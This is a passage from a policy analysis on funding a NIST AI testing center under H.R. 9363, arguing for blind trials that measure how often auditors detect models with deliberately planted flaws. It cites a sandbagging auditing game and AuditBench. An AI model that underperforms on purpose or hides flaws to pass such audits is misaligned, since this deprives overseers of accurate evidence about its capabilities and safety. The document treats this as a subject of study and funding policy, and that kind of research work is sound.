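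A stopgap law kept agencies largely at their 2026 funding levels until 11 December (Akin, *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame*, 2026). The White House was preparing for another extension, to 31 March (Akin, *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps*, 2026). Some Democrats wanted a shorter one, ending in February (Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026). If the extension lasts until the end of March, the center will have operated at the old rate for half the fiscal year and received about $5 million.

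The new Congress would then decide the rest. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but it is unclear what they will do about AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A bill will still usually need 60 votes in the Senate, and the president can veto it.

### Testing models and testing the tests

Most of the center's known work is testing models and writing guidance. When it tests whether a new model can help with cyberattacks, what it learns about that model may be urgent but loses value when the developer releases a successor. Research on how often such tests miss a dangerous ability would apply to every model that developers and governments test the same way, at least until models change enough to make the method unreliable.

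NIST already does some research of this second kind. Its statistical report AI 800-3 and its draft guide to uplift tests can help testers avoid mistakes, but neither shows how many hidden flaws an auditor finds. Measuring that would take experiments, and four seem most useful.

NIST could maintain a secret supply of the planted-flaw models described in the previous section and lend them to auditors. It could use them in blind trials to measure detection and false alarm rates, and send one model to several laboratories to see how much their results differ. It could also compare forecasts made before a model's release with what happened afterwards.

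The sandbagging game by Taylor and colleagues gives a rough idea of what a blind trial might cost. Their investigators spent 48 hours on each model. Suppose a trial includes 100 flawed models and 100 sound ones, and an auditor's time costs $150 an hour:

cost for one audit team = 200 models × 48 hours × $150 = $1.44 million

If ten teams each audited all 200 models, their time would cost $14.4 million. That is more than the center's 2026 appropriation and 72% of the annual amount in H.R. 9363. NIST would also have to pay for computing and for making the models.

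A cheaper design would divide the 200 models among the ten teams, with each auditing 20. The teams' time would cost $1.44 million in total. The trial could estimate the teams' average detection rate, but it couldn't measure any one team's rate precisely, because each would see only about ten flawed models. A team that found seven of the ten could have a true detection rate from about 35% to 93%. With H.R. 9363's budget, NIST could therefore find out whether audits generally work, but would struggle to rank auditors unless it used automated ones or spent most of its money on the trial.

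Comparisons between laboratories are similarly limited by how many laboratories take part. If eight laboratories test the same model and their results have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the 95% range for the true standard deviation is roughly 2 to 6 points. With 20 laboratories, the range narrows to about 2.3 to 4.4 points. Funding could pay existing laboratories to take part, but it could not quickly raise the number of competent ones to 20.

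Tracking models after release depends less on money than on developers, who have the records of how people use their products. NIST could still publish forecasts in advance and collect reports of failures. Along with H.R. 9363, the House committee approved a bill that would have NIST run a voluntary program to track AI vulnerabilities and flaws. The reports would give researchers some outcomes to compare with earlier tests, although companies could decline to take part.

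### Whether better tests would change decisions

The case for paying NIST to do this research rests on five claims:

1. Important decisions depend on safety tests and audits.
2. The accuracy of these methods is largely unknown.
3. AI companies and auditors have too little reason to measure it.
4. NIST is well suited to the research.
5. Lack of money is what prevents NIST from doing more of it.

Recent events cast some doubt on whether important decisions depend on tests. Earlier in 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reports that the NIST center played only a minor role. The center appears to have tested the Anthropic model days before the controls took effect, but its results seem to have had little influence on a decision shaped by competing presidential advisers and business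 leaders. A more accurate test would not have helped officials who were deciding on other grounds.

Companies rely on tests more directly, since their own policies tie safeguards and release to test results. OpenAI cancelled a planned release after internal tests in September. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, a federal official would also have to judge whether private verifiers' methods were adequate before licensing them. Better evidence about the tests would help with these decisions even if the White House ignored it. It might also make the center's results harder to ignore, but nobody has shown this.

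### How much is already known

NIST has stated that the accuracy of current methods is uncertain. In a post on measurement science, it wrote that "many evaluations of AI systems do not precisely articulate what has been measured," let alone whether the measurements are valid. The Technology Modernization Fund gave a similar reason for supporting NIST's work. Its *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future* describes the lack of standards and reliable evaluation methods as a threat to government operations and public safety.

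The government has no standard way to test how safely AI agents operate in the real world, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*. In that article, the researcher Sayash Kapoor explains that older tests checked only the final outcome, such as whether an agent had booked a flight, and so missed errors along the way.

One could object that researchers are already filling these gaps without a new NIST program. Within about two years, Anthropic has built auditing games and a public set of models with planted flaws, the UK institute has run a blind test for sandbagging, and OpenAI has compared its forecasts with real use. Setting up a government program might take longer than these studies did.

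Those studies leave gaps that NIST could fill, however. AuditBench covered only 14 behaviours, and the UK institute's sandbagging test covered only five models. In several of the studies, developers examined their own methods on their own models. None compared independent audit firms on the same secret models, the comparison a regulator or customer would most want when choosing an auditor.

Members of Congress have worried about the quality of this field before. When the AI Safety Institute was new, Frank Lucas, the Republican who then chaired the House Science Committee, and Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, led a letter to NIST about how the institute would award research funds. Their complaints, according to COSSA's *Congressional Leaders Seek Clarity and Commitment in NIST AI Safety Research Funding*, included self-referential findings, a lack of rigorous critique, and disagreement over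 basic definitions. The letter supports the view that the methods need testing, but it is also a warning that more money could produce more of the same research unless NIST awards it through open competition and has outsiders check the results.

Lofgren now supports a larger budget. She said at the June meeting that she would have backed Obernolte's $100 million amendment, according to FedScoop.

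Another objection is that even well-designed research could create false assurance. An auditor that caught 90% of planted flaws might advertise the figure as proof that the models it clears are safe, although real flaws could be harder to find. NIST could reduce this risk by publishing separate results for each type of flaw and listing the types the trial left out. Poor results would also be useful, because they would reveal failures that nobody may know about at present. An auditor that missed 70% of planted flaws would struggle to present its work as strong evidence of safety.

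### Why companies and auditors might not do the research

When a developer pays for a large blind trial, its competitors can use the published findings for free. The developer may also have to delay a product, or explain why it released earlier ones, if the trial shows that its tests miss half of all hidden flaws. An auditor has even less reason to publish a low detection rate, since clients could move to a rival that has never measured its own.

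But companies also have reasons to find out whether their tests work. An undetected flaw can lead to an expensive incident, as OpenAI learned from the attack on Hugging Face. A developer may also want evidence to show to customers and insurers. OpenAI published its forecasts of misbehaviour even though some were poor, and it has asked for more money and support for the NIST center, according to 24-ore. A company might make such a request and support the research either because it values independent checks or because it expects a respected government test to help sell its products.

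Companies' own studies are still unlikely to be enough. A developer can choose which results to publish, and it normally cannot give a competitor's testers models with secret flaws to examine. Auditors could organise a shared trial, but each would have to accept the risk of coming last. A public body could run the trial under the same rules for everyone and publish results that no participant would choose to release. This argument supports public funding, but not necessarily for NIST.

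### Whether NIST is the right body

Supporters point to NIST's long experience. In *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy lobbying group, describes NIST as a trusted and impartial leader in technical standards for fields from cybersecurity to manufacturing. The group urged Congress to provide the additional $47.7 million NIST requested for AI research, standards and testing that year. NIST's face recognition testing program also supports the argument, because it kept its test data secret, treated every developer alike and published the results.

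The center's recent history supports the opposite view. It has lost two directors and stopped publishing its assessments of models, and the White House has gained more influence over its work. A trial that made a company the administration favoured look bad, or one it disliked look good, would face the same pressure.

H.R. 9363 would only partly solve this problem. Transformer argues that writing the center into law would make it harder for an administration to eliminate. The bill would also require the center to follow NIST laboratories' review procedures when it publishes, as far as the director considers practicable. But the director could decide whether to publish an evaluation, so the current halt could continue under the law.

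The bill's confidentiality rules could also hinder research on audits. They would forbid NIST to publish information that a "covered entity" provides for the center's work unless the entity agrees. Covered entities include organisations able to evaluate advanced AI systems as well as those able to develop them. An audit firm in a blind trial might therefore claim its verdicts on the test models as confidential information and refuse to let NIST publish them. NIST could avoid this by making consent to publication a condition of taking part, but the weakest auditors might then stay away.

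Some secrecy is necessary to protect trade secrets, test questions and the details of weapons tests, but publishing a method's overall detection rate would not reveal any of these. Congress could require NIST to publish error rates and sample sizes while keeping the questions, model files and company records confidential.

People who oppose federal oversight of AI may instead worry that a larger testing center would gradually become a regulator. The Trump administration has largely relied on companies to police themselves. Transformer reports that Ryan Baasch, the deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed for terms friendlier to industry in the dispute over Anthropic's models, and it describes his demands as closer to the views of David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. H.R. 9363 addresses the concern about regulation by giving the center's director no power to make or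 enforce rules. It also bars every level of government from using information a company supplies to regulate that company's related activities.

The drawback of that protection is that a state regulator could not use the records a developer gave NIST against the company, even if they showed that its tests had missed a serious danger. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice argues, in the Associated Press report relayed by 24-ore, that leaving laboratories to police their own models weakens independent checks. Someone who shares his view might find research with no regulatory force useful, but would not see it as a replacement for a regulator. Sceptics should find research on methods easier to accept than tests of individual models, because a detection rate cannot be used to decide which products to ban. The research could even show that a proposed audit requirement would waste money.

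### Whether money is the obstacle

Obernolte expects the center to need close to $100 million a year. He told a House hearing in July 2026 that the Hugging Face attack "underscores the urgency" of its mission, as FedScoop reports. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, agreed at the same hearing that the center would benefit from more resources. He said it was hard to recruit experts who could easily earn more at private companies, and he wanted the center to bring them in for temporary "tours of duty".

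H.R. 9363 would help with this, but only for up to 15 technical experts. The center could hire them outside the normal federal rules, at salaries no higher than the Vice President's, which is below $300,000. Even at $300,000 each, their salaries would total $4.5 million a year, less than a quarter of the $20 million, so the center would reach the limit on experts long before it ran out of money to pay them. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the limit, but withdrew that one too.

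The comparison with Britain suggests that resources matter. According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list vulnerabilities that the UK institute found, but none from the NIST center. Money may not explain the whole difference, because the institute also has closer links to other parts of its government. The center's findings may also have been less visible because it had less freedom to publish them.

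The administration could fix several of the center's problems without a new appropriation, for example by appointing a permanent director and letting the center publish again. More funding would not compel a developer to hand over its latest model for retraining. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that with the funding in H.R. 9363 the center could do much the same work as now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

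Congress set aside $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement science in 2026, which is another reason to question whether money is the main obstacle. A small blind trial would seem to qualify for this money, and its $1.44 million in auditors' time would be less than 3% of the total. NIST could perhaps have run one already if it had considered the work important enough. But Congress described the $55 million as support for "ongoing" efforts, so a new trial might have to replace something else. NIST's wider budget for 2027 is also uncertain.

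A larger general budget would therefore allow research on testing methods but not guarantee it. The center would face constant demand to test the latest model, and an urgent national security request would usually take priority over a trial that might take a year to produce results. Congress could protect the research by reserving part of the money for it. Ten percent of the budget in H.R. 9363 would be $2 million a year, slightly more than the cost of the auditors' time in the cheaper trial. Ten percent of $100 million would be $10 million, which could pay for a regular supply of new models with planted flaws and several trials a year.

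### Other ways to pay for the work

Congress could also give the money to another organisation, or split it between several.

| Possible funder or host | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | Funds university researchers, who can usually publish freely | Cannot easily get access to private models; its budget may fall |
| Energy Department laboratories | Supercomputers and experience with national security work | Much of the work might remain classified |
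| UK AI Security Institute | More money and staff, and experience with auditing games | Answers to another government |
| A NIST foundation | Could raise private money and support NIST's work | Donors might have an interest in the results |
| Fees from AI companies | Makes the industry pay for research on its own audits | Too few audits to raise much money without high fees |

The NSF would be the natural choice for basic research, such as finding out whether planted flaws resemble real ones. Its independence from the center would help if political pressure kept NIST from publishing. But the House spending bill for 2027 would cut the NSF's budget by 20%, to $7.0 billion, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026). The president had proposed a cut of nearly 55% and the closure of the directorate that funds social and behavioural science, where the idea of construct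 validity developed. The Senate committee's bill would provide $8.8 billion. A university with an NSF grant would still have to persuade developers to share their models.

Some lawmakers have considered moving the center to the Energy, State or War departments, according to Transformer. One reason is that the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which could conflict with publishing bad news about an important industry. The Energy Department already has computing agreements with AI companies and knows how to handle dangerous information, so it would be a good place to study tests of whether AI can help people make nuclear or biological weapons. But customers of ordinary audits need to see the error rates, and a department accustomed to classified work could make the secrecy problem worse.

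The United States could also leave much of the research to Britain and use the published results. Relying on Britain alone would be cheaper, but its institute would choose which questions to study, and American developers might not let a foreign government retrain their most advanced models. H.R. 9363 would allow the center to collaborate and exchange staff with similar bodies abroad, so the two countries could divide the work or repeat each other's trials. Repeating a trial would reveal mistakes that either institute might miss.

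In *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency's AI Mandate*, the Federation of American Scientists proposes a foundation to support NIST's AI work. Similar foundations already raise private money for federal health agencies. A NIST foundation could pay for a trial while Congress debated the budget, and perhaps offer fellowships to experts whom NIST could not afford to hire. The most obvious donors would be AI companies and people who made their money from them, so the foundation would need rules to stop donors from choosing the auditors, the flaws or the publication date.

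Fees would avoid dependence on donations but might raise little. If each basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, as Brundage and colleagues estimate, and the auditor pays 10% into a research fund, raising $2 million would take about 33 to 67 audits a year, and there are only a handful of frontier developers. A levy based on a developer's revenue or spending on AI could raise more from the same few companies, but Congress would have to make it compulsory.

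Universities and NIST could split the work. Universities would study how to plant realistic flaws, and NIST would keep the secret models, run the trials, and be required to publish the error rates. If NIST lost the freedom to publish, the universities could still report their research, but the only independent comparison of auditors might go unpublished.
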